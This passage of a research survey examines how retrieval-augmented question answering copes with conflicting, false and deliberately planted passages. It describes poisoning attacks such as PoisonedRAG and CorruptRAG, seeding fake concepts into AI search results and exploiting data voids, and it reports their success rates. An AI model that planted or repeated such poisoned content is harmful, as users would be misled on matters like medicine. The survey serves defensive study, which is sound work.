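# Answering cautiously from conflicting or poisoned sources in retrieval-augmented question answering

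## Retrieved passages, conflicting claims and planted text

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers questions from documents instead of from its training alone. A search step fetches passages that seem relevant to the question and adds them to the model's prompt. ChatGPT's web search, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews work this way, as do many tools that search a company's own files. The documents can fill gaps in the model's training and cover events after it ended. But the answer then depends on the documents, which may be wrong, out of date, or written by someone who wants the system to answer incorrectly.

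### From question to reply

The user asks a question, which the system may rewrite into search terms. A retriever compares the question with the texts in the collection and returns the closest matches. It typically does this by turning each text and the question into vectors, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts on similar subjects. A filter then reranks the matches and drops some. Finally, the generator, a language model, writes the reply.

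A passage is a piece of text that reaches the generator, and k is the number of passages kept for a question, often five or ten in experiments. In the simplest design, the system joins the instruction, the question and all k passages into one prompt, and the model generates an answer in a single step. Because the passages share a prompt, a single bad one can keep the model from using the others properly.

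The problem is what the generator should do with those k passages after retrieval and filtering. Better search would help, but no filter catches everything, so the generator has to handle whatever gets through.

### Why passages disagree

Retrieved passages often disagree, even without an attack. In *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2024) took 1,510 questions that an earlier dataset had marked as unambiguous and fetched up to ten Google results for each. Crowd workers read the results one at a time and found that they led to different answers for about a quarter of the questions. A search for the date of Kendrick Lamar's first album returned July 2011, June 2003 and the end of the 2010s.

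That quarter is a rough figure. One worker labelled each question, and when one of the researchers rechecked 50 of them, the two agreed only moderately on whether there was a conflict (a Cohen's kappa of 0.615, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The questions were also short and factual, with a single right answer. Close to 40% of questions beginning with "how" had conflicts, so a system that takes whatever people type will probably encounter conflicts more often than a quarter of the time.

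Retrieved passages can disagree without disputing any facts, because a question can have more than one reading. If the question is what the capital of Georgia is, one passage may say Tbilisi and another Atlanta, and both are right. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026) calls a question ambiguous only if its valid answers can't all hold under one reading. Passages with tips on organizing a desk also differ, but the tips are compatible, so there is no conflict to resolve.

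Sources also conflict because facts change over time. A page that names a company's former chief executive was correct when it was written. This is a problem for a system that repeatedly answers the same question from live search, the setting that *RADAR* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) sets out to defend. If the system keeps its earlier answer, it will resist an attack but miss a real change, and if it follows the newest page, it will accept both.

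Passages can also contain plain errors, such as a mistyped date or a wrong name that one site copies from another. In other cases, competent people have looked at the same evidence and disagree, and counting the passages on each side doesn't resolve the dispute. Much of the retrieved text is noise that is on the right subject but doesn't contain the answer, and a model may extract an answer from it anyway.

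Attackers add two more causes, poisoning and prompt injection. Poisoning means adding false passages to the collection or the web so that the retriever picks them up and they change the answer. Prompt injection means planting instructions to the model rather than false facts. A planted passage is one whose content an attacker controls. All other passages are called honest, though they may still be false.

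Ideally, the reply would vary with the cause. It would cover both Georgias, name the current chief executive, describe the dispute fairly and leave out the planted text. But the generator receives only text, in which these causes look alike. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, took passages that answered a question correctly and swapped a single name, year or number. In a passage identifying the singer of a song, Tami Lynn became Anne Archer. The altered passage, which still includes the birthplace, reads well and is as relevant as before, but it is false. An audit of 200 such swaps rated 87% of them fluent or borderline, and a person writing a false passage from scratch could make it fluent more easily than a program making substitutions.

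Relevance is, if anything, a worse guide, because an attacker has to make a planted text relevant for it to be retrieved. In *PoisonedRAG*, the attack that later defences commonly test against, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) require that the retriever pick the planted text for the target question and that the model give the attacker's answer when that text is all it has. Filters for odd-looking prose do little better. In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) tested a filter based on perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is to a language model. It lowered PoisonedRAG's success rate only from 62% to 60% of questions.

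### What the attacker can do

In *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) assume a powerful attacker who controls up to k' of the k retrieved passages, can write anything in them and can put them at any rank. The attacker also knows the defence, its settings, the model's weights, the collection and the user's question.

Few real attackers have all of that. The one in PoisonedRAG can neither read the collection nor query the model. The assumption is still useful because a defence tested only against known attacks looks safer than it is until someone designs an attack to beat it. A proof that covers every possible text in the k' places also covers attacks designed later.

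The main weakness is that the designer has to guess k' beforehand. Chen and colleagues assume a defender who doesn't know whether an attack is under way, let alone how many passages it has affected, and this is usually true in practice. Xiang and colleagues mostly test k' = 1 with k = 10, reasoning that an attacker is unlikely to capture all of a search engine's top results. That seems fair for a question that thousands of pages answer, but doubtful for an obscure one.

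An attacker who can alter existing pages can do more damage than one who can only add passages. Each added passage pushes the lowest-ranked honest passage off the list and leaves the others in the same order, whereas an attacker who alters pages can target the best ones. Suppose k is 10 and the six top-ranked passages answer the question correctly. Adding two passages pushes out the ninth and tenth, which were no use anyway, leaving six good passages against two planted ones. Altering two of the six good passages leaves four against two.

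### The honest-majority limit

That count matters because no method works past a certain point. Xiang and colleagues separate honest passages that help answer the question from honest ones that don't, and observe that the task makes sense only while the helpful honest passages outnumber the planted ones.

Suppose A is the true answer, three honest passages give A, and three planted ones give B. In a second possible world, B is true, the three passages for B are honest, and the attacker wrote the three for A. The generator receives the same six passages in both worlds, so any rule it follows gives the same reply in both. Whether that reply is A or B, it is wrong in one of them. The same problem arises when planted passages outnumber honest ones. If four passages are honest, two are planted, and the attacker can plant no more than two, the ambiguity disappears because the reversed world would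 require four planted passages.

The argument assumes that the generator has nothing else to go on. A trustworthy outside fact would break the tie, and one candidate is the closed-book answer, which the model gives from its training without seeing any passages. Xiang and colleagues exclude it, reasoning that retrieval would be unnecessary if the model's memory were reliable. They also exclude search rank and timestamps, since an attacker can manipulate both. A designer with good reason to trust particular sources, such as a company's own controlled documents, can do better than the limit suggests.

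In another respect the limit is too optimistic, because honest passages may be wrong, and three sites repeating one mistake outnumber a fourth that is correct. Clear majorities are also scarce even without an attacker. In the Google searches that Liu and colleagues collected, only 29% of the questions with a conflict had an answer that at least half the results supported.

Although the two-worlds argument rules out a reliably correct answer, the system can still avoid being wrong by reporting both A and B or declining to choose.

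### Three replies and four measures

The generator can therefore answer, hedge or refuse. Hedging means reporting the competing answers, or qualifying one, without presenting any as settled. Research papers often call refusing "abstaining". For the Kendrick Lamar question, an answer would be "2011", a hedge would be "some sources give 2003 and others 2011", and a refusal would be "I couldn't establish the date".

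Accuracy is the share of questions the system answers correctly. Attack success rate is the share of attacked questions on which it gives the attacker's chosen answer. Coverage is the share of questions it answers rather than refuses, and a false refusal is a refusal on a question it would otherwise have answered correctly. Suppose a system faces 100 attacked questions. It answers 50 correctly, gives the attacker's answer to 20, gives other wrong answers to 10 and refuses 20. Its accuracy is 50%, its attack success rate is 20% and its coverage is 80%. If it would have answered 12 of the refused questions correctly without its refusal rule, those 12 are false refusals.

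None of these numbers means much alone, since a system that refuses every question has an attack success rate of zero but is useless. The false refusal rate also depends on which questions are counted. Setiawan counts refusals only among questions that the model had answered correctly from good passages, to avoid penalizing it for declining questions beyond its ability. Hedged answers are hard to score. A reply that names both the true answer and the planted one might count as a success for the system, for the attacker or for neither, depending on the scoring rule.

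### Attacks in the laboratory

In the 2024 paper PoisonedRAG, Zou and colleagues planted five texts for each target question in a collection of 2,681,468 texts. The system then gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the target questions from Natural Questions, a standard question-answering dataset. The paper's headline success rate is 90%.

Zhang and colleagues later tested PoisonedRAG and 12 other attacks under common conditions, with five passages per question and GPT-4o-mini, a small model, as the generator. PoisonedRAG succeeded 62% of the time on Natural Questions, a lower rate than in the original experiments. The researchers think the difference is probably due to the language model, since the original one is no longer available. They then added more texts containing correct answers to the collection, first a moderate number and then a large one.

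The table compares PoisonedRAG with a variant of CorruptRAG, an attack from *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025). CorruptRAG was designed to use only one planted text per question, so each text had to be more effective. The column of planted passages is based on the benchmark's retrieval scores, which imply that the benchmark used five planted texts per question for both attacks.

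| Attack | Collection | Planted passages among the five (average) | Accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | original | 4.8 | 27% | 62% |
| PoisonedRAG | moderately enlarged | 2.4 | 65% | 11% |
| PoisonedRAG | greatly enlarged | 1.0 | 89% | 3% |
| CorruptRAG | original | 4.8 | 4% | 88% |
| CorruptRAG | moderately enlarged | 2.0 | 36% | 50% |
| CorruptRAG | greatly enlarged | 0.9 | 74% | 20% |

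In the original collection, planted passages filled nearly every retrieval slot, far beyond the honest-majority limit, so no method of combining the passages could have corrected for them. The 27% of correct answers under PoisonedRAG presumably came mostly from the model's own memory. Even without an attack, retrieval from this collection returned only one passage with the right answer for most questions, so a single planted passage would have been enough for a tie. In the enlarged collections, honest passages displaced the planted ones.

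With CorruptRAG in the moderately enlarged collection, only two of the five passages were planted on average, yet the attacker got the chosen answer half the time. PoisonedRAG, with slightly more planted passages, managed 11%. These averages can mislead, since some questions will have had four planted passages and others none. Still, it looks as though a generator that takes all the passages in one prompt doesn't simply give the answer that most of them support, and that the wording of a planted passage can count for more than its share of the context. A better generator could therefore make these attacks less successful.

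Zhang and colleagues compared ten models that were current in early 2025 and found all of them substantially vulnerable, though Claude was markedly more resistant than the rest. Because models have changed since then, the percentages are safer to use for comparing conditions than for predicting how a system built today would perform.

### Planted pages in live search

Laboratory attackers write directly into the collection, whereas attackers on the web have to publish a page and hope that the system retrieves it. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested this on ten AI search products, including ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok and DeepSeek. The researchers invented a concept with no presence on the web and used ordinary accounts to post about it on public platforms that these products often cite. Eight of the ten products cited the posts within seven days.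 In the strongest result across the publishing experiments, markers that the researchers had put in their posts appeared in 65.7% of later responses. In a single purchase, they also paid a marketing vendor $14 to spread an invented research topic. The vendor had posts up on five platforms within 28 minutes, and one search product cited a post within the hour.

The results depended heavily on where the posts were published. A self-hosted WordPress site was still uncited after a week and 40 posts. The invented concept was also easier to plant than other topics. Southern (2026), in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, a trade-press report on the study, notes that attempts with other topics mostly failed. Liu and colleagues do not claim that they can reliably control arbitrary answers.

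It is easy to plant false claims about an invented concept because no honest page competes with them. In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) studied data voids, which are searches for which little or no reliable text exists. For example, a parent might ask whether a supplement called Ulvexa is safe for a child when every page about Ulvexa comes from someone promoting it. They published one page for each of 56 voids and questioned ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro. The planted content, or at least a link to it, appeared in 31% of responses, and in 42.3% when the page had medium or high visibility to search engines. Asking in a sceptical tone helped only slightly. Of the responses that cited or used the planted content, 26.8% included a warning.

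If the retrieved set contains no useful genuine passage, a single planted passage forms a majority. Nothing contradicts it, so a generator that answers cautiously only when passages conflict would not do so here.

Obvious signs that a source is fake may not stop chatbots from repeating its claims either. Gavi's *The fake disease that fooled the internet* recounts how, in 2024, a group of scientists posted findings about "bixonimania", an eye condition they had made up, and credited the funding to the University of Fellowship of the Ring and the Galactic Triad. Chatbots later treated the condition as real, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. The false information may have come from their training data rather than live search, so the episode is weaker evidence about retrieval.

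Chatbots are less likely to repeat well-known falsehoods. Huo (2026), in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*, reports that NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested chatbots and search engines on false narratives spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked them and did better than the search engines, although the AI summaries above search results did less well. Fact-checkers had presumably written about many of those stories already, but nobody has had any reason to debunk a newly invented supplement.

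## Setting the costs of a wrong answer, a hedge and a refusal

Whether a system refuses too often depends on how much harm its mistakes do. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) gave two OpenAI models 4,326 short factual questions. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined the rest. o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and declined almost none. By accuracy alone, o4-mini is better. But if a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses a tenth of a point, GPT-5-mini scores higher. If a wrong answer loses a full point, both models score below zero, so a program that refused every question would score higher than either.

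The penalty for refusing can also reverse a ranking. *Controlled Acquisition and Abstention in Three-Channel Score Conflicts* (2026) compares a threshold rule, which may refuse, with a majority vote, which answers every case. If refusing counts as correct on mixed and ambiguous cases and carries no penalty there, the threshold rule scores 0.826 and the vote 0.252. If every refusal counts as an error and is penalized, the threshold rule drops to -0.064 while the vote still scores 0.252.

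### The reject-option rule

Give a correct answer 1 point and a refusal 0, and let a wrong answer cost c points. If the answer has probability p of being right, then answering earns, on average,

p − c(1 − p) = p(1 + c) − c.

If a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −c and a refusal scores 0, answering has a higher expected score than refusing when the probability p that the answer is correct is greater than c/(1 + c). With c = 1, the system should answer when p is above 0.5, with c = 4 when it is above 0.8, and with c = 9 when it is above 0.9. With c = 0, it should always guess.

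Weighing errors against refusals is a much older idea than language models. Chow (1957), working on machines that read printed characters, assigned weights to errors, rejections and correct readings and looked for the best system under those weights. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) describes an optimum rejection rule, and researchers now use the terms "Chow's rule" and "the reject option".

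Papers put the rule on different scales, so equivalent penalties can look different. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) usually assigns a cost of 0 to a correct prediction, 1 to an error and something in between to a rejection. On that scale, c = 4 is the same as a rejection cost of 0.2. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) gives 1 − τ for a correct answer, −τ for a wrong one and 0 for a refusal, so c = 4 becomes τ = 0.8. Kalai and colleagues give 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and t for a refusal, so c = 4 becomes t = 0.8. On all of these scales, the system should answer when its probability of being correct is above 0.8.

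Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argued in an earlier preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, that models guess because most benchmarks give "I don't know" no credit. They proposed stating the threshold t and the penalty for a wrong answer, t/(1 − t), in the question, much as some school exams warn that wrong answers lose marks. (The preprint prints a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but its formula gives 3, the figure in the later paper.) Retrieval doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a test that counts only correct answers still rewards guessing when a search fails to settle the answer.

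The 2026 paper tried this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. All four refused more often as the stated penalty rose, but they all scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9. The paper also tested the simple precaution of generating two answers and refusing if they disagreed. Without a stated penalty, this cut Gemini's accuracy from 71% to 61%. If each error loses a point, however, it raises Gemini's score from 0.43 to 0.52. With a penalty of four points per error (c = 4), those figures imply a rise from about -0.41 to 0.25.

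If a designer doesn't set the cost of a wrong answer, the model's own threshold for answering implies one. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) puts that threshold at 38.6% confidence for Gemma 27B, a Google model, when the prompt states none. Solving c/(1 + c) = 0.386 gives a cost c of about 0.63, which might suit a quiz but is low for a system that answers questions about medicines.

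### Adding the hedge

A system that can also hedge needs another row in the payoff table and a second probability. Let q be the probability that the right answer is among the answers listed in the hedge. This probability can't be lower than p, because the hedge includes the leading candidate.

| Reply | If it gives or names the right answer | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | +1 | -4 |
| Hedge | +0.4 | -1 |
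| Refusal | 0 | 0 |

These payoffs are a choice. A hedge that includes the correct answer scores less than a correct answer alone because the user still has to work out which candidate is right. A hedge that misses the correct answer does less damage than a wrong answer because the user knows to be careful. If q is the probability that the hedge includes the correct answer, its average score is 0.4q − (1 − q), or 1.4q − 1, which is better than refusing when q is above about 0.71.

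At q = 0.95, a hedge scores 0.33. Answering scores 5p − 4, so it beats hedging only when p is above about 0.87. Without the option to hedge, the system would answer from p = 0.8 upwards. Hedging therefore replaces answers when p is between 0.8 and about 0.87, and it replaces every refusal. Refusing is the best reply only when there is a substantial chance that the passages don't contain the right answer.

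A pair of candidates may be worth only 0.2, rather than 0.4, if the user has to act at once and can't check them. The hedge then has an expected value of 0.14 at q = 0.95, and answering becomes the better choice when the answer's probability of being correct is above about 0.83. The value assigned to a hedge should also fall as the list gets longer, or the generator could push q towards 1 by naming everything it found.

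In *CATWAY* (2026), a robot faces a similar decision and picks whichever of three actions has the lowest expected loss. Carrying out an unsafe instruction has a loss of 20, while asking about it has a loss of 2. The method estimates the probabilities separately from the losses, so an operator can change the losses without refitting anything. The same separation would help in question answering, where a system could store p and q for each question and apply the payoff table last.

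Having two probabilities matters. *EVIDENTIALRAG* (Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha, 2026) also chooses between a direct answer, a reply that explains the conflict and a refusal, but it uses a single uncertainty score. It divides each passage's weight between the candidate answers and ignorance, meaning that the passage doesn't settle the question. When it combines two passages, it multiplies their ignorance weights together and adds some or all of the conflict between the passages.

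Suppose one passage puts 0.9 on A, another puts 0.9 on B, and each leaves 0.1 to ignorance. If all the conflict counts as uncertainty, the combined score is 0.01 + 0.81 = 0.82. Two nearly irrelevant passages, each with 0.1 on A and 0.9 on ignorance, have a combined score of 0.81. The scores are almost the same, but the first pair calls for a hedge and the second probably for a refusal. The generator also receives a summary of the evidence, which may let it distinguish the two cases. On the ambiguous questions in CRAG, a benchmark for retrieval-augmented systems, Hossain and colleagues estimate that their method produces false or unsupported content 34.8% of the time, against 45.3% for an earlier method called Corrective RAG. So the method may still help, even though its score barely separates cases with different payoffs.

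Training schemes can also set their own penalties. In *ERA*, Shin, Cha and colleagues (2026) train a model to prefer "I don't know" even to the correct answer when neither its memory nor the passages support that answer. They do this to avoid rewarding lucky guesses, which get the full point in the payoff table above. ERA also counts a question as answerable if any retrieved passage contains the right answer, so its scoring treats a refusal as a mistake even when every other passage contradicts that one.

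### Six passages against two

The rule needs a value for p. *CalibraRL* (2026), a training method for retrieval-augmented models, uses the average probability that the model assigned to the words of its reply. This takes little computation, but it measures how readily the model produced those words, and a planted passage that states a false answer can make them very easy to produce. Another way to estimate p is to count the passages that support the answer.

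Suppose six passages give answer A and two give B. Each independent honest passage is right with probability 0.7, and a wrong passage gives the other candidate. The two candidates start out equally likely, and the probability q that one of them is right is 0.95. The probability of this pattern is 0.7^6 × 0.3^2 if A is right and 0.3^6 × 0.7^2 if B is right. The first is larger by a factor of (0.7/0.3)^4, or about 29.6. The probability p that A is right is therefore 0.95 × 29.6/30.6, or about 0.92.

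The exponent is 4 because A leads by four passages. Under these assumptions only the lead matters, so a designer can turn the calculation into a rule about the vote margin.

If one of the passages may be planted, the cautious course is to assume the worst case for A, that it is one of the six supporting A, and give it no weight. Similarly, if four of the six were copied from the same source, they count as one piece of evidence, though detecting the copying is a separate problem. The table keeps q at 0.95, so hedging scores 0.33 in every row.

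| Assumption | Count, A to B | p | Average payoff from answering | Best reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight are honest and independent | 6 to 2 | 0.92 | 0.59 | Answer |
| One A-passage is planted | 5 to 2 | 0.88 | 0.40 | Answer |
| Two A-passages are planted | 4 to 2 | 0.80 | 0.01 | Hedge |
| Four A-passages share one origin | 3 to 2 | 0.665 | -0.68 | Hedge |

Copying does more harm here than two planted passages.

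The result also depends on the assumption that honest passages are right 70% of the time. If they are right only 60% of the time, p for the original six-to-two count falls to about 0.79, and the system should hedge even before accounting for a possible attack. The break-even accuracy is about 64%. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) notes that Chow's rule doesn't require the exact probability, only which side of the threshold it is on. It is therefore worth checking whether the passages might be right less than 64% of the time, but not whether p is 0.92 or 0.94.

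### Calibration against an opponent

A system is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so about 80% of the answers it rates at 0.8 should be correct. A designer can check this on questions with known answers and adjust the probabilities to fit.

Even without an attacker, Chow's rule depends on the accuracy of those scores. Chow assumed that the true probabilities were known, but in real problems they usually aren't, as *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) points out. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities are inaccurate. The paper suggests using a separate threshold for each class of data.

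Even a change from one set of trivia questions to another can make the probability estimates unreliable. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, asked 12 versions of small open models whether their own answers were correct and converted the responses into calibrated probabilities. When Moon fitted the conversion on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, another set of short factual questions, a threshold of 0.75 let through 29% of the answers and scored worse than refusing every question. Fitting it on PopQA and applying it to TriviaQA made the system cautious instead. Calibration on past ordinary queries is therefore weak protection against someone trying to defeat it.

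An attacker is a worse problem than a change in the questions, because the attacker can search for wrong answers that the system gives a high probability. Suppose a system gives 1,000 ordinary answers a probability of 0.92 and 920 of them are right, so it is perfectly calibrated. An attacker then plants passages for 50 more questions and rewrites the passages until the system gives a wrong answer to every one, also with a probability of 0.92. Overall accuracy falls only to about 88%, which might not look alarming on a dashboard, even though the true value of p is zero on the attacked questions.

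Adding known attacks to the calibration data helps only with those attacks. A higher threshold makes a new attack harder, but anyone who knows the threshold can work out how convincing the planted text has to be. A limit on the number of planted passages is more reliable, because two planted passages can add at most two votes, however persuasive they are, provided that the model reads each passage separately.

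### Worst-case and expected cost

Strict worst-case reasoning would make the system refuse every question, because refusing always scores 0, while the worst score is -4 for answering and -1 for hedging. A usable version has to apply the worst case to only some of the uncertainty. The six-to-two table applies it to which passages are planted and uses averages for honest mistakes.

A designer who minimizes expected cost would instead estimate the probability of an attack and weigh the outcomes with and without one. Let x be the probability, given the eight passages the system has seen, that someone planted two of the passages supporting A. Without an attack, answering earns 0.59 and hedging earns 0.33. The outcomes under an attack depend on who planted the passages.

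A promoter might push A whether or not it is true. The two planted passages are then no evidence about the answer, and after discarding them the system still earns 0.01 by answering. In that case, hedging is the better policy only when x is above about 46%. If an attacker plants only falsehoods, the attack itself means that A is wrong. Answering would then lose the full 4 points, and hedging becomes better once x passes roughly 6%.

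That gap is the main difficulty with expected cost. The designer needs to know how often attacks happen and what the attackers want, and both can change in response to the system. If the system answers freely because attacks are rare, attacking it becomes more worthwhile. The worst-case rule avoids the estimate of x, though the designer still has to choose k'. The rule loses about a quarter of a point on every unattacked question where it hedges instead of answering. It also discards suspected passages without counting them against A, so it would overrate A if the designer knew someone was planting falsehoods.

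Expected cost seems the more sensible basis when a company writes and controls the documents in the collection. It is harder to defend for open web search, because nobody has a reliable figure for x on a user's particular question.

### Trivia and medicine

Even a system with a perfect estimate of p needs set costs for a wrong answer, a hedge and a refusal. Kalai and colleagues point out that an invented meaning for an acronym does less harm than a false capacity limit for an elevator. They prefer to state the penalty in each test question because real harm is hard to quantify and depends on the use.

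For a pub quiz, suppose a wrong answer loses 0.5 points and a hedge that misses the right answer loses 0.25, with the other payoffs and q unchanged. The threshold for answering rather than refusing is then one third, and the system should answer in all four rows of the six-to-two table. Even at 3 to 2, answering scores about 0.50 points on average, compared with about 0.37 for hedging.

Now suppose the question is the maximum dose of a drug for a child. Let a wrong answer lose 19 points and a hedge that leaves out the right dose lose 10, though these values are also only illustrative. Answering beats refusing only when p is above 0.95, and p can't exceed q, which is 0.95. So the system should never answer at this value of q, no matter how many passages agree. Hedging scores -0.12, so refusal is the best reply in every row.

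To change that, the system would need better evidence that the right dose appears in the passages, not more votes for A. With q at 0.99 and the original six-to-two count, answering would be worth about 0.15 and hedging about 0.30, so the best reply would be to report both doses.

Setting refusal at zero assumes that a parent who gets no answer will ask a pharmacist, and this needs checking as well. Some will guess or try a worse website. If the average refusal therefore loses more than 0.12 points, the hedge is the better reply even at q = 0.95.

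## Asking the model to be cautious in a single prompt

The simplest way to make a generator cautious is to add an instruction to its prompt, either to refuse if the passages don't contain enough information or to be wary of unreliable passages. The generator still receives all k passages at once and replies in one step. This takes no training or extra model calls. It works well when the search has found nothing useful, but much less well when a passage clearly states a false answer.

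### Enough information, true or not

A model that follows an instruction to refuse "if there isn't enough information" has to judge whether the passages are sufficient. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines context as sufficient if there is a plausible answer to the question given the information in it. "Plausible" means only that the answer is of the right kind, such as a place for a question about someone's birthplace. The definition allows the answer to be wrong because a working system has no answer key to check it against. The altered passage that names Anne Archer instead of Tami Lynn as a song's singer is therefore sufficient context.

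Contradictory or inconclusive passages are insufficient unless they also contain information that settles the question. For example, a passage that says only that Ali lives in Paris doesn't establish which country he lives in, since there is also a Paris in Texas, but the added detail that he took the train to Marseille settles it.

A generator that followed this definition literally would answer from a lone planted passage. It would also refuse in the earlier six-to-two example, where answering can be better.

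Models can judge fairly well whether the context is sufficient to answer a question when that is their only task. Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 test cases. But when Joren and colleagues had the larger models of the time answer questions from insufficient context, the models often gave a wrong answer instead of refusing. They also answered correctly 35% to 62% of the time, so a system that refused whenever the context was insufficient would lose many correct answers.

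### The same questions with good and bad passages

Setiawan built a benchmark, GRAB-RAG, to separate missing evidence from misleading evidence. It has 500 questions from Natural Questions and 500 from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions often need facts from two passages. Setiawan tested Phi-4-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, which have 3.8 to 8 billion parameters and can run on one consumer graphics card.

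The model sees each question with five passages, in up to four versions. In the supportive version, the dataset links all five passages to the correct answer. In the degraded version, it links three to the correct answer, and the other two are on the right subject but don't contain the answer. In the missing version, all five are on the right subject but don't contain the answer. The misleading version has four passages like these, plus one in which a program has replaced the correct answer with a false one. The model should answer in the first two versions and refuse in the other two. Only 532 of the 1,000 questions allowed a clean replacement, so the misleading results cover only those.

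Setiawan compared five policies. The baseline prompt tells the model to answer using only the passages and doesn't mention refusing. The second policy adds an instruction to refuse if the passages don't contain enough information, and the third has the model reason about whether they do before deciding. The last two keep the refusal instruction and check the result against the model's closed-book answer.

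The table averages results over the three models and two datasets. The false refusal rate covers only questions that the model answered correctly from supportive passages when given the refusal instruction, so the 0.0% in the second row is true by definition.

| Policy | Questions answered, misleading passages | Questions answered, supportive passages | False refusals, supportive passages | False refusals, degraded passages |
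|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of refusing | 58.2% | 91.7% | 0.2% | 2.2% |
| Told to refuse | 41.6% | 79.3% | 0.0% | 8.7% |
| Told to reason first | 37.8% | 78.5% | 5.3% | 11.5% |
| Closed-book comparison | 13.3% | 33.4% | 49.8% | 55.7% |
| Closed-book check with NLI | 14.0% | 54.7% | 31.0% | 51.4% |

When the evidence was missing, the refusal instruction kept every model from answering more than 1% of the questions on either dataset. Most of this effect disappeared when one false passage was added. Llama went from answering none of the Natural Questions items to answering 74.3%. Across all models, 63% of the answers given under this instruction repeated the planted name or number, and only 3% were correct.

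Asking the model to reason first made little difference, probably because it was still reasoning about whether the passages contained enough information to answer. The false passage does contain enough, so a model that checks this carefully will still accept it.

The models were harder to mislead on HotpotQA than on Natural Questions, refusing 81.7% of misleading questions compared with 52.4%, averaged over the five policies. Setiawan suggests that swapping one name often breaks the link between the two facts needed to answer a HotpotQA question, and that the models detect the break. However, an attacker who writes the whole passage can keep the link intact.

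The refusal instruction also has a drawback that the false-refusal column doesn't show. On supportive passages, it turned 378 answers into refusals, of which 173 had been correct and 205 wrong. If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 4, that is a gain of 647 points. But Setiawan scored the answers by exact match, and 134 of the 205 marked wrong shared at least one word with the correct answer. If those 134 were acceptable answers in different wording, the instruction loses 23 points instead. The instruction may still be worth using, but its benefit comes mainly from questions where the evidence is missing or false.

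In the misleading version, none of the other four passages contradicts the false one, so the set looks just like one in which a single correct passage answers the question and four don't. GRAB-RAG never includes a set with only one correct passage, because it fills the supportive and degraded sets by repeating the correct passages. A rule that refused whenever only one passage gave an answer would therefore do very well on the benchmark, but it would also refuse every question that only one good source covers. Better prompt wording can't solve this, so the last two policies also use the model's memory.

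### Checking the answer against the model's memory

In the closed-book comparison, the model answers once from the passages and once without them. If the model refuses to answer from the passages, the system refuses too. If the model refuses to answer without them, or rates its confidence in that closed-book answer below 50 out of 100, the system keeps the answer from the passages. Otherwise the system compares the two answers word by word and refuses unless they nearly match.

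The other check replaces the word comparison with a natural language inference (NLI) model, which classifies whether one text supports, contradicts or is neutral towards another. The model compares each passage with the statement that the closed-book answer is correct, and the system refuses to answer if any passage contradicts that statement.

Both checks cut the rate of answers on misleading passages to about 14%, but the closed-book comparison also refused half of the questions the model could answer from good evidence. The comparison had no useful middle setting. When Setiawan lowered the required overlap between the two answers from 0.8 to 0.2, on a scale where 1 means the same words, false refusals fell only to 40.4%, and answers on misleading passages rose to 16.9%.

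The checks don't help when the model has no answer of its own. Phi refused 95% of the HotpotQA questions closed-book, so there was rarely anything to compare, and the share of misleading questions it answered fell only from 13.6% to 13.0%.

A confident but wrong memory does more damage, because the system refuses when a correct passage disagrees with it. On the questions used for the misleading test, the models' closed-book answers were right only 12% of the time, but when the models did answer, they gave an average confidence of 91 out of 100. With the closed-book comparison, Qwen refused about three quarters of the Natural Questions items that it could answer from good passages. People add retrieval because a model doesn't know something, so this check works worst in the cases where retrieval is most useful.

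The third failure occurs when the model's memory contains the same false answer as the passage, so comparing the two doesn't reveal the error. With Llama on Natural Questions, none of the answers that passed the NLI check on misleading passages was correct. An attacker could exploit this by promoting a mistake that models already make.

To find out how many of the false refusals came from the model's bad memory, Setiawan gave the NLI check the true answer, which a real system would not have, in place of the closed-book one. For Llama on Natural Questions, false refusals on supportive passages fell from 30.5% to 1.1%. On degraded passages they only fell from 63.9% to 58.3%, possibly because the NLI model treats on-topic passages that lack the answer as contradictions. Real search results usually contain some of these passages, so even a model with an excellent memory might refuse far too often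 with this check. Setiawan presents both checks as diagnostic tools, not as defences to deploy.

### A warning that made the attack more successful

Another simple option is to warn the model about bad evidence instead of telling it when to refuse. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, compared replies to the same questions with and without an instruction to be cautious about unreliable evidence. They used Llama 3 8B, five passages per question and planted texts from PoisonedRAG. With one planted passage per question, adding the instruction raised the share of replies that endorsed the attacker's answer from 35% to 61% on HotpotQA and from 42% to 55% on Natural Questions.

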